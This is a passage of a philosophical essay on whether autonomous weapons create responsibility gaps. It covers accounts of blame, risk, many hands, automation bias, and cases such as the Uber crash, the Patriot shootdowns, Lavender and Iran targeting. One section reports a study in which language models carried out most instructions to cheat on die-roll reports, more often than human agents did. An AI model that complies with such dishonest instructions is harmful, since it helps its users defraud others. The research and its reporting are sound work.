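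In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) defines a commander as controlling an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she did not. If she orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound at a set time, she controls the bombing. If she orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control whether it hits a particular truck, because it might easily have chosen another truck or none. But she does control whether trucks in the region are at any risk, and Himmelreich thinks this is enough for her to be responsible. He compares her with a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. Nobody would excuse the killer because he does not control which victim dies.

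Himmelreich sometimes says the commander controls a "probabilistic outcome", in which the drone flies and either bombs some target or bombs none. This description is too broad. That outcome occurs whatever the drone does after launch, so controlling it only means controlling the launch. It is more helpful to say, as he also does, that the commander controls a risk. In the ambulance case, the commander raised the probability that her munitions would make at least one wrong attack from zero to about 18%, and she could have kept it at zero.

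Sparrow could still reply that Himmelreich is describing accountability, whereas Sparrow was also asking whom to blame. In Himmelreich's example, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, but the rescue fails and the climber and one of the rangers die. The leader has to explain her decision, and perhaps apologise, but she is to blame only if she was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich calls her responsible because she is answerable. He also says that anyone can foresee that a weapon might attack the wrong people. That is true, but almost anything might go wrong, and being vaguely aware of that is not enough to make someone blameworthy. He also leaves open how improbable a death can be before the commander stops being responsible for it.

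In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard summarises the argument of his article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. He argues that a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not, with nothing in between, and he thinks it is not. In his view, the weapon decides nothing itself and only carries out procedures that people have designed, and it makes no moral difference whether the procedures run in software or in an office building full of workers. People are responsible if they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If nobody could have known, the death was an accident. If he is wrong and the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and it may have rights that make it wrong to send it to war.

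Child soldiers are a counterexample to this dilemma, since they are agents but are not fully responsible for what they do. Robillard also concedes that autonomy comes in degrees when he writes "in direct proportion". A reader commenting on his essay objects, more practically, that when a machine fires because of both what engineers taught it and where an officer sent it, it may be almost impossible to work out how much blame each person deserves. Robillard is right, though, that talk of a gap can be convenient for designers and commanders who would rather not look at their own mistakes.

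### How much risk is tolerable?

Simpson and Müller think that some deaths are nobody's fault, and that this does not make it wrong to use a weapon. In their example, if a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But nobody is to blame for the deaths if the bridge is swept away by a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, and making it strong enough to survive would have wasted money needed elsewhere. They call the reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level", which for a drug may be a rate. A malaria drug that makes 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate may be worth selling. Its maker would not be to blame for those hallucinations but might still owe compensation.

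They assign responsibility for weapons in the same way. Public authorities have to set and enforce a tolerance level, engineers have to build weapons that meet it, and commanders have to use the weapons within their limits. Anyone who fails to do so is to blame for the deaths that result. Even if everyone does their part, there may still be civilian deaths for which nobody is to blame.

The tolerance level cannot simply be whatever minimises total deaths. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with a population of 20 million in which each person faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying. The policies in the table, some of which they take from the philosopher James Lenman, would reduce expected deaths in different ways.

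| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Protect everyone equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Protect some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing a minority would save more lives than protecting everyone equally, but only by quintupling the risk to a million people. Simpson and Müller reject it for that reason. They compare autonomous weapons with the policy in the last row. Soldiers who no longer have to fight in person gain most. The enemy's civilians also benefit, but only if the weapons endanger them less than an all-human force would, so Simpson and Müller make that a condition of using the weapons. They also require the risk to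 be as low as is technologically feasible.

Whether the commander in the ambulance case met the condition depends on the alternatives. Suppose human crews, making the same forty attacks, would have misidentified 1 vehicle in 100. The probability of at least one wrong attack would then have been about 33%, well above the munitions' 18%. If the crews would have misidentified only 1 in 400, it would have been about 10%, and the commander would not have met the condition. A more accurate weapon can also put civilians in more danger if it is used more often. If munitions are so cheap that the commander makes 200 attacks where crews would have made forty, the expected number of wrong attacks is 1, compared with 0.4 for the less accurate crews.

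Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Simpson and Müller come close to assuming what they need to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but it is much less clear what it means for an AI system that behaves unpredictably and depends on the work of many manufacturers, programmers and users. This uncertainty is a large part of the worry about responsibility gaps. The objection is strongest for weapons that keep learning, because a test result may be a poor guide to how the weapon will behave a month later. It is weaker for a munition with fixed software, if the munition was tested in conditions like those in the field.

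### Accepting blame in advance

Someone could also fill the responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing would agree beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever the machines did, even if nothing else connected that person with the machines' actions. The person would take on this burden in exchange for the prestige of the office. In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) call a similar commitment a "moral gambit", which, according to Oimann, also involves people willingly accepting responsibility before anything has gone wrong.

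Agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. If a mother promises to take the blame for anything her adult son does, and he murders someone, she does not become a murderer. Oimann similarly objects that such arrangements can at best settle who pays for the harm. They would not satisfy the victims' resentment, because the person who accepted responsibility might have done nothing wrong.

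Still, a general who had to sign for the munitions would have a strong reason to read the test results first. If she signed without reading them, people could blame her even without the agreement. If she read them carefully and reasonably decided to go ahead, her signature would make her answerable for the ambulance but not blameworthy. Advance acceptance is therefore more useful for making people careful, and for ensuring that someone has to explain what happened, than for establishing moral responsibility.

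### The risk and the deaths

Suppose two commanders each release forty munitions, with the same test results and for the same purpose. One batch hits forty military vehicles, while the other hits thirty-nine and an ambulance. Both commanders ran an 18% risk, and nothing either of them thought or did explains the difference in results.

Himmelreich argues that the second commander is responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly speaking, for the destruction of that ambulance. He notes that other philosophers disagree. Some believe in moral luck, the idea that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Others trace responsibility for such an outcome back to an earlier choice that the person did control, as one might with the driver who has epilepsy.

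If the risk was unreasonable, it is fair to blame the second commander for the deaths, and there is no responsibility gap. Perhaps the vehicles were a few parked supply trucks that could have waited for a crewed aircraft. Taking the risk was wrong because people might die in this way, and they did. A woman whose brother was in the ambulance could rightly tell the commander, "You gambled with his life, and he died." It still seems unfair to blame the second commander more than the first, but she would be blaming the commander for what the gamble led to, without implying that the first commander's gamble was any less reckless.

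The risk might also have been reasonable. Suppose the vehicles were rocket launchers about to fire on a town, and every other way of stopping them was more dangerous to civilians. If the commander had checked the test results and used the munitions properly, she would not be to blame for running the risk or for the deaths. Nobody else would be to blame either, unless they had been careless. She would still have to tell the families why she released the munitions. The state might owe them compensation, and somebody would have to find out what had gone wrong before anyone used the munitions again.

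This outcome satisfies much of what Sparrow asks for. The families can learn who took the risk and why, although nobody had a reason for destroying the ambulance. If Sparrow's requirement means that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death, it is too strong, because artillery also kills civilians, sometimes after everyone has taken proper care. Oimann cites Patrick Taylor Smith's similar point that deaths for which nobody is accountable already occur routinely when humans fight. The requirement is more plausible if it means that somebody must be able to justify the decision that led to the death, but then a well-tested autonomous weapon can meet it.

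An army would be reckless to give bombs to a machine it knew it could not predict. This applies even to the aircraft that bombed the surrendering soldiers, which seems a harder case because no error rate covers a machine that forms its own reasons for killing. The more obviously unpredictable a weapon is, the easier it is to blame the people who deployed it. A gap in responsibility remains only if the machine passed every reasonable test and then did something nobody had reason to expect. Such cases are possible and may become more common as machines become more complicated, but they look more like accidents than a new moral category.

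### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is four problems, only one of which is about blame. That one is the culpability gap, which Matthias and Sparrow describe. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why a program made a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot find out why a government agency acted as it did, perhaps because a private company wrote its software and keeps the details secret. In an active responsibility gap, people do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or they know it but lack the skill or motivation to do it.

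The replies to Sparrow address different parts of this problem. The examples in the table apply if something more than bad luck went wrong in the ambulance case.

| Gap | What it might look like | Which replies help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody is to blame for the deaths | Himmelreich and Schulzke help to find people who took bad risks. Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes there are none. |
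| Moral accountability | The commander cannot tell the families why the munition took an ambulance for a military vehicle | Himmelreich's commander can explain why she took the risk, but not what the software did. |
| Public accountability | Parliament asks why an error rate of 1 in 200 was acceptable, and the manufacturer keeps its test data secret | Simpson and Müller's regulator would have to see the data. Champagne and Tonkens would give parliament an official to question. |
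| Active responsibility | Each team of engineers assumes that another has tested the software on ambulances | Simpson and Müller assign the duties, and signing in advance gives people a reason to carry them out. |

None of these replies makes the software easier to understand. An official who has accepted responsibility for a munition may understand no better than the families why it targeted the ambulance. Better records might help, but Oimann points out that knowing every cause of a death would not settle who deserved blame for it.

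Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also show that learning machines are only one source of these gaps. A badly organised ministry can lose track of who approved what without using any AI, and a supplier can keep ordinary software secret. Matthias's own concerns seem to have changed. His *From coder to creator* (2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple and the rich, who can afford to ignore the rules. He was complaining about people who escape responsibility, which is a different problem from nobody deserving it.

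### Do responsibility gaps matter?

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that these need not be a problem. There is a good case for his view where weapons are concerned. Suppose one army kills four civilians through its soldiers' negligence, and another, using carefully tested machines, kills two through nobody's fault. Any civilian in the area would rather face the second army, even though only the first has people to blame for the deaths.

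A critic replies that a gap which leaves people unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The reply appears in an abstract on the Oxford research archive's page for Taddeo and Blanchard's paper. The objection depends too much on the word "gap". Someone can regret that nobody is to blame and still think this matters much less than the two extra deaths.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give more substantial reasons for concern. If engineers and officers expect to have an excuse whenever something goes wrong, they have less reason to prevent it. Victims may be less likely to receive compensation, and people may lose confidence that they can understand and put right the wrongs done to them. The worry about incentives is the most serious, but it applies mainly when people have been careless and can blame the machine. In those cases somebody is responsible, even if nobody can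 prove it. When everyone has taken proper care, blaming one of them would not make the next person more careful.

Danaher describes another consequence, which he calls the retribution gap. According to Oimann, Danaher starts from psychological evidence that people want to find someone to punish when they see serious harm, and argues that as robots do more of the harm, this desire will more often have no suitable target. Oimann thinks that compensation cannot solve this and that a full solution would have to include retribution. But if nobody did wrong, nobody deserves to be punished, even if the victims' families want it. The greater danger may be that an innocent person is punished anyway. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's warning that people may look for a scapegoat, and the commander whose name is on the order would be an easy one.

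In later work Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. As Oimann summarises it, people should sometimes prefer to leave a decision to an autonomous system without trying to close the gap that results. Danaher has in mind tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something of great moral importance. Suppose a medic has one place left in a helicopter and two wounded soldiers who will die without it. Whichever soldier she leaves behind, she may feel for the rest of her life that she killed him. A machine that chose by a fair rule would spare her that without treating either soldier worse. Sparing a commander the choice of whom to attack is harder to defend, because a commander, unlike the medic, can usually avoid the choice by not attacking.

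## Does sharing a decision with a machine dilute human responsibility?

The commander in the ambulance case decided alone to release the munitions, but most attacks involve more people. One analyst chooses the data for the targeting software, another checks what the software proposes, a lawyer reviews the target, an officer approves the strike and a crew carries it out. If the strike kills a family by mistake, each of them can say they did only a small part and the software did much of the rest.

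The common claim that sharing a decision with a machine dilutes human responsibility can mean two things. Each person may deserve less blame because so many people contributed, or each may deserve as much as ever but feel less responsible or receive less blame from others. Experiments can test whether people feel less responsible or receive less blame, but deciding whether they deserve less requires moral argument.

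### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, distinguishes this problem from responsibility gaps in general, because a gap can also arise in a committee of three. The targeting board that approved a strike all three of its officers opposed is one example of such a gap.

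A simpler vote raises a problem about responsibility even when everyone agrees. Suppose three officers vote on whether to bomb a house, and two votes are enough to approve the strike. All three know that a family lives there and that the house has no military value, and all three vote for the strike. Each can truthfully say, "If I had voted no, it would have gone ahead anyway."

| Votes for the strike | Result | Could one supporter have stopped it by voting no? |
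|---|---|---|
| 1 | No strike | There was nothing to stop |
| 2 | Strike | Yes, either of them |
| 3 | Strike | No |

When three officers decide by majority vote and all three support an action that kills people, each vote is a cause of the deaths under the legal scholar Richard Wright's test. The test counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any two of the votes were sufficient, and neither would have been enough without the other. This is a better answer than blaming people only for what they could have prevented on their own. Under that rule, two officers who outvoted a colleague would be to blame for the deaths but three who agreed would not, and it is absurd that a third supporter could clear the other two.

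In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) try to keep the idea that people are responsible for a harm only if they could have prevented it. They count someone as responsible if that person had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. If nobody had such a strategy, they look for someone who could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if the harm occurred, and call that person second-order responsible. Suppose the officers vote aloud, one after another. Once the first two have voted yes, the third cannot change the result. But if either of the first two had voted no, the strike could have gone ahead only if a later officer who could have stopped it voted yes. The first two officers are therefore second-order responsible for the deaths.

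This idea is useful for designing procedures because it shows that voting in turn leaves fewer excuses than voting at once. But it excuses the third officer, who voted to kill a family, because that officer happened to speak last. The vote may not have caused the deaths, but the officer is still to blame for casting it.

Jiang and Naumov also report a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about votes on several criteria. Unless one person decides for the whole group, such a procedure will leave a responsibility gap or "fragment" responsibility. Armies often similarly require a single named officer to approve each strike. This makes it easier to know whom to question, but it does not clear an analyst who ignored a warning.

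Now suppose that software casts one of the three votes. The two officers who vote with it have no better excuse than before, since they still know about the family and choose to bomb the house. They would have an excuse if the software wrongly identified the house as an empty weapons store and they had good reason to believe it, but they would have the same excuse if a human analyst had misled them. Adding a contributor, whether human or machine, makes people less to blame only when it deprives them of knowledge or control that they could not reasonably have kept.

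### An impossibility theorem for accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that sharing decisions with sufficiently independent machines makes it impossible to assign responsibility properly. They model groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

1. Nobody has a share without having had a causal effect on the outcome.
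2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that person did and knew.
3. At least one party has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups that contain a loop, in which a person's actions influence a machine and the machine's output influences the person in turn. Each machine has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is the extent to which it acts outside human approval, multiplied by the extent to which its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let *L* be the lowest score among the machines in such loops and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that there are outcomes which only the members of that loop affect, and which none of them can foresee with a probability above 1 − *L*. By the second condition, their shares can then add up to no more than

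*n* × (1 − *L*).

The shares add up to less than the required total of 1 whenever *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. In a loop of three, the threshold is two-thirds. If *L* is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The proof also assumes that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would want and a policy of its own, that the loop settles into a single stable state, and that anyone has some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if they have a causal effect on it. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they note that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether real systems resemble it. The theorem does not apply if a person reviews a machine's proposals and the machine does not adapt to the review, which is how many targeting tools are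 supposed to work.

The main weakness is that the second and fourth conditions can conflict even without a machine. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. He could foresee a one-in-six chance of this, so the second condition limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth. Nobody else did anything, so the other five-sixths belongs to nobody. But he is obviously fully to blame. The same rule would limit the commander in the ambulance case to an 18% share because she ran an 18% risk. Foresight matters because it helps to determine whether someone should have taken a risk, but it does not limit how much they are to blame.

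The fourth condition treats blame as a fixed sum, which is a mistake, as the example of the two drowners showed. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the condition by citing the legal rule that each of several defendants can be liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, but under that rule the liabilities add up to more than the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga also accept that the impossibility disappears if a causal link between the group as a whole and the outcome is enough for responsibility. Their theorem gives a good reason not to divide responsibility according to these four conditions, but it does not show that nobody can answer for what independent machines do.

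### The person nearest the machine

People can also receive more blame than they deserve. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, expects the same to happen to people who supervise drone swarms in disasters unless organisations make clear who is accountable for what.

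On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for times when Uber's own system was driving.

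The Board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

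Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. It was reasonable to blame her, because she could have braked and watching the road was the main part of her job. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Uber, which had recently reduced the crew of its test cars from two to one, should have planned for this. It was unfair that the only person prosecuted had very little say over how the car worked.

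### Telling a machine what to do

Delegating to machines may also make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some gave the program an exact rule for each number, some chose a set of example reports for it to learn from, and some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

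| How participants reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By giving a program exact rules | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for it to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and moving it one notch from there counted as partial cheating. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported.

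In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a language model. There was no clear evidence that they asked the model to cheat more often than the human. But in this study and a similar one about tax, the four models carried out roughly 60% to 95% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money. Developers have since replaced those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

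Both results matter for weapons. An officer who tells a machine to "maximise enemy losses" can avoid thinking about how it will do so, like the participants who set the dial to profit. A machine may also carry out an unlawful order that a soldier might have refused. Neither effect excuses the officer, who is to blame for a vague order if its likely results were easy to foresee.

### Taking a machine's advice

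A person who approves whatever a machine proposes hardly shares in the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested it with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or civilian location. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could then change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile.

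The first experiment had 135 participants, and the second, run online, had 423. Participants almost never reversed their judgement when the robot agreed with them, but when it disagreed they did so in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. In the first experiment, their initial judgements were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

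The participants were not necessarily foolish to defer to the robot. They found the task hard, didn't know that the advice was random, and were never told whether they had been right. They were also more likely to stand by their first answer when they had felt confident about it. Deferring would have saved lives if the robot had been more accurate than they were, but it was dangerous because they had no way of knowing how accurate it was. In an army, the people who supply the software can find out how accurate it is, and are to blame if they don't.

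How much people defer to AI seems to depend on how much they know about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an aircraft identification task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to a targeting system could make an officer trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

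Some evidence about soldiers is encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds less automation bias in a group from the US Military Academy at West Point than in the general public, and calls this the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. It also points out that senior organisations can make bad decisions about AI even if the individual operator is careful. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice in military decisions, participants often said that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people do not always know why they made a choice, and this study relied on what participants said, whereas Holbrook and colleagues measured what their participants did.

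### Whom people blame

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a missile strike that would hit a terrorist compound but endanger a child. The decision fell to a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51% about the drone. More than 80% of the participants who were comfortable making these judgements said the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But they blamed the human pilot less for launching the strike than for cancelling it, and this difference was smaller for the machines. Malle and colleagues think people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify the pilot's actions, and are less likely to see a machine this way.

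*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) presented participants in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the aircraft morally responsible, and partly excused the humans involved. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a laboratory experiment that used punishment to measure blame, found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

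According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, earlier research on how people judge AI is inconsistent. The results also seem to conflict with Elish's account, in which the human gets too much blame. But both can happen, because people who read about a killer robot may blame the robot, while a prosecutor, who cannot charge a robot, looks for the person who was next to it.

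These experiments are hard to generalise to war. The participants in the die-rolling studies stood to gain a few cents, and nobody could die. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and most of their participants had no relevant training. Automation bias could be weaker in an officer who has used the same system for months, seen some of its mistakes and worked with colleagues who check the results. Fatigue, fear, an impatient superior or an enemy trying to deceive the software could make it stronger. The experiments show that people can defer or cheat under certain conditions, but not how often officers do so in combat, let alone how leaders would treat AI advice in a nuclear crisis.

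### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence reported that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile flying towards the battery. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have signalled that it was friendly, was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and lacked communications that could have told them more about the situation. The ministry's inquiry also criticised the criteria by which the system recognised missiles, the crew's training and the rules for firing. In 2005 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises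 the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software.

These official findings describe a problem of many hands. The crew who shot down the Tornado had to approve the launch, so a human was in the loop, but they had little time and almost no information with which to correct the machine. Unless they ignored a sign that the target was an aircraft, it would be unfair to blame them much for the deaths. The people who set the recognition criteria, designed the training and sent the battery out with poor communications had far more time to think. Whether they were to blame depends on how much warning they had of such errors, since a bad procedure can result from an honest mistake.

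### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation into software called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers alleged that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. According to the investigation, the army accepted the results after checking a sample and finding about 10% were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

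The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it was lawful. Neither the investigation nor the army's reply is an official finding. They may also describe different things, since an army can require independent checks that its officers fail to make.

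If the allegations are accurate, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people means that about 3,700 were wrongly marked as militants. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. We cannot tell from these figures how many of those people the army attacked. But a check that only confirms the target's sex could not catch most of the errors, because a wrongly marked man would pass it.

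Officers who worked this way would have formally approved every strike while doing little to prevent mistakes. They would bear some blame, because they would have known how little they were checking. The commanders who accepted the error rate and the 20-second check would be at least as much to blame, because they would have made that choice in advance, knowing roughly how many people it would put at risk. If instead the army's account is accurate and analysts investigated each target properly, the software would have had much less influence on who died, and the blame for a wrongful strike would depend on how well the analysts did their work.

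### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System software had helped propose and rank targets, and that it used Anthropic's language model Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, confirmed that his forces were using AI to sort through large amounts of data. He said humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot.

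A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but an officer did not necessarily spend 86 seconds on each, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them months earlier. Cooper's assurance that a human makes the final decision also does not show how carefully people reviewed each target, since the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza could have said the same.

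On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that an unpublished, preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the error to outdated information about the site. Members of Congress asked whether AI had helped select the school, but the reporting at the time did not establish that it had.

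Outdated information can mislead people with or without AI. If an analyst failed to update a record, and an officer approved the target without asking how old the record was, both may be to blame, regardless of what software passed the record between them. To judge them fairly, an investigator would need to know how long the officer had to decide, whether the screen showed the record's date, and how often reviewers rejected targets the system proposed.

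## Is it wrong to let a machine kill even if someone answers for it?

Suppose an army solved every problem of blame in the ambulance case. The commander signed for the munitions, an inquiry published what went wrong, a court punished anyone who was careless, and the state compensated the families. Many people would still object that a machine should not have chosen whom to kill. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note that critics have had trouble explaining why this is worse than a human choosing. The three look for a deontological objection, which here means one that would count against a weapon even if it won a just war with the fewest possible deaths.

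### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two objections of this kind. One is that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, because programmers give them rules and no list of rules can capture it. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that applying even the subtlest moral code mechanically would sometimes give an answer that seemed wrong. For example, a machine programmed to fire at anyone carrying a rifle would kill a shepherd guarding his flock with one. On his blog, Danaher replies that engineers don't have to write the rules, because a machine can infer its own from a large set of examples (Philosophical Disquisitions, *Should We Stop Killer Robots?*, 2015). Language models now support his reply, since they learn largely from examples and can apply the rule against killing prisoners to new cases.

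Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, argues that a targeting decision is not flawed simply because a machine made it. She thinks a robot can avoid nearly all wrongful harm without being a sophisticated moral thinker, if people do the moral thinking first and limit where it operates. For example, a navy might release a torpedo that attacks only submarines, in waters where every submarine belongs to the enemy. As *A case for “killer robots”* explains, she does not try to show that morality can be turned into rules. Her argument is less helpful in a town, where telling whether a man on a roof is a sniper or is repairing it may take judgement on the spot. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow similarly thinks that autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against infantry in cities for the foreseeable future, but that the usual criticisms do not rule out constrained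 uses against particular sorts of target.

The other objection by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would apply even to a machine with flawless judgement:

1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, such as defending the innocent.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
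4. So they cannot kill for the right reasons.
5. So there is a serious moral objection to using them, though a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

They support the first step by describing a racist who longs to kill members of an ethnic group. When war breaks out, he enlists and kills only enemy soldiers, within the rules. They also describe a sociopath who follows the rules but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight. Recruiters will inevitably miss a few sociopaths, but an army that chose autonomous weapons would be more like one that recruited sociopaths as a matter of policy.

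Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later conceded that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that a weapon incapable of bad motives is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, have good ones. This answers the example of the racist well, since a machine hates nobody, but it does not answer the example of the sociopath, whose fault is indifference. Still, much of the unease about him is surely a fear of what he will do when nobody is watching. If we knew that he would never break the rules, we would have much less reason to be uneasy.

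It is also unclear why the weapon needs reasons of its own. A bullet has none, and we judge a shooting by why someone fired. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses whom to kill. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, though they would still count it as an improvement in sparing civilians. But neither mine has reasons, and it is hard to see why the reasons of the person who lays it, good or bad, would become worse because the mine can spare children.

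The objection can be outweighed, so its strength matters. Danaher compares a soldier of sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that does not act for moral reasons and picks the wrong one 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. Anyone who prefers the soldier because of his motives has to think those motives outweigh 150 more attacks on wrong targets.

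### Frightened soldiers

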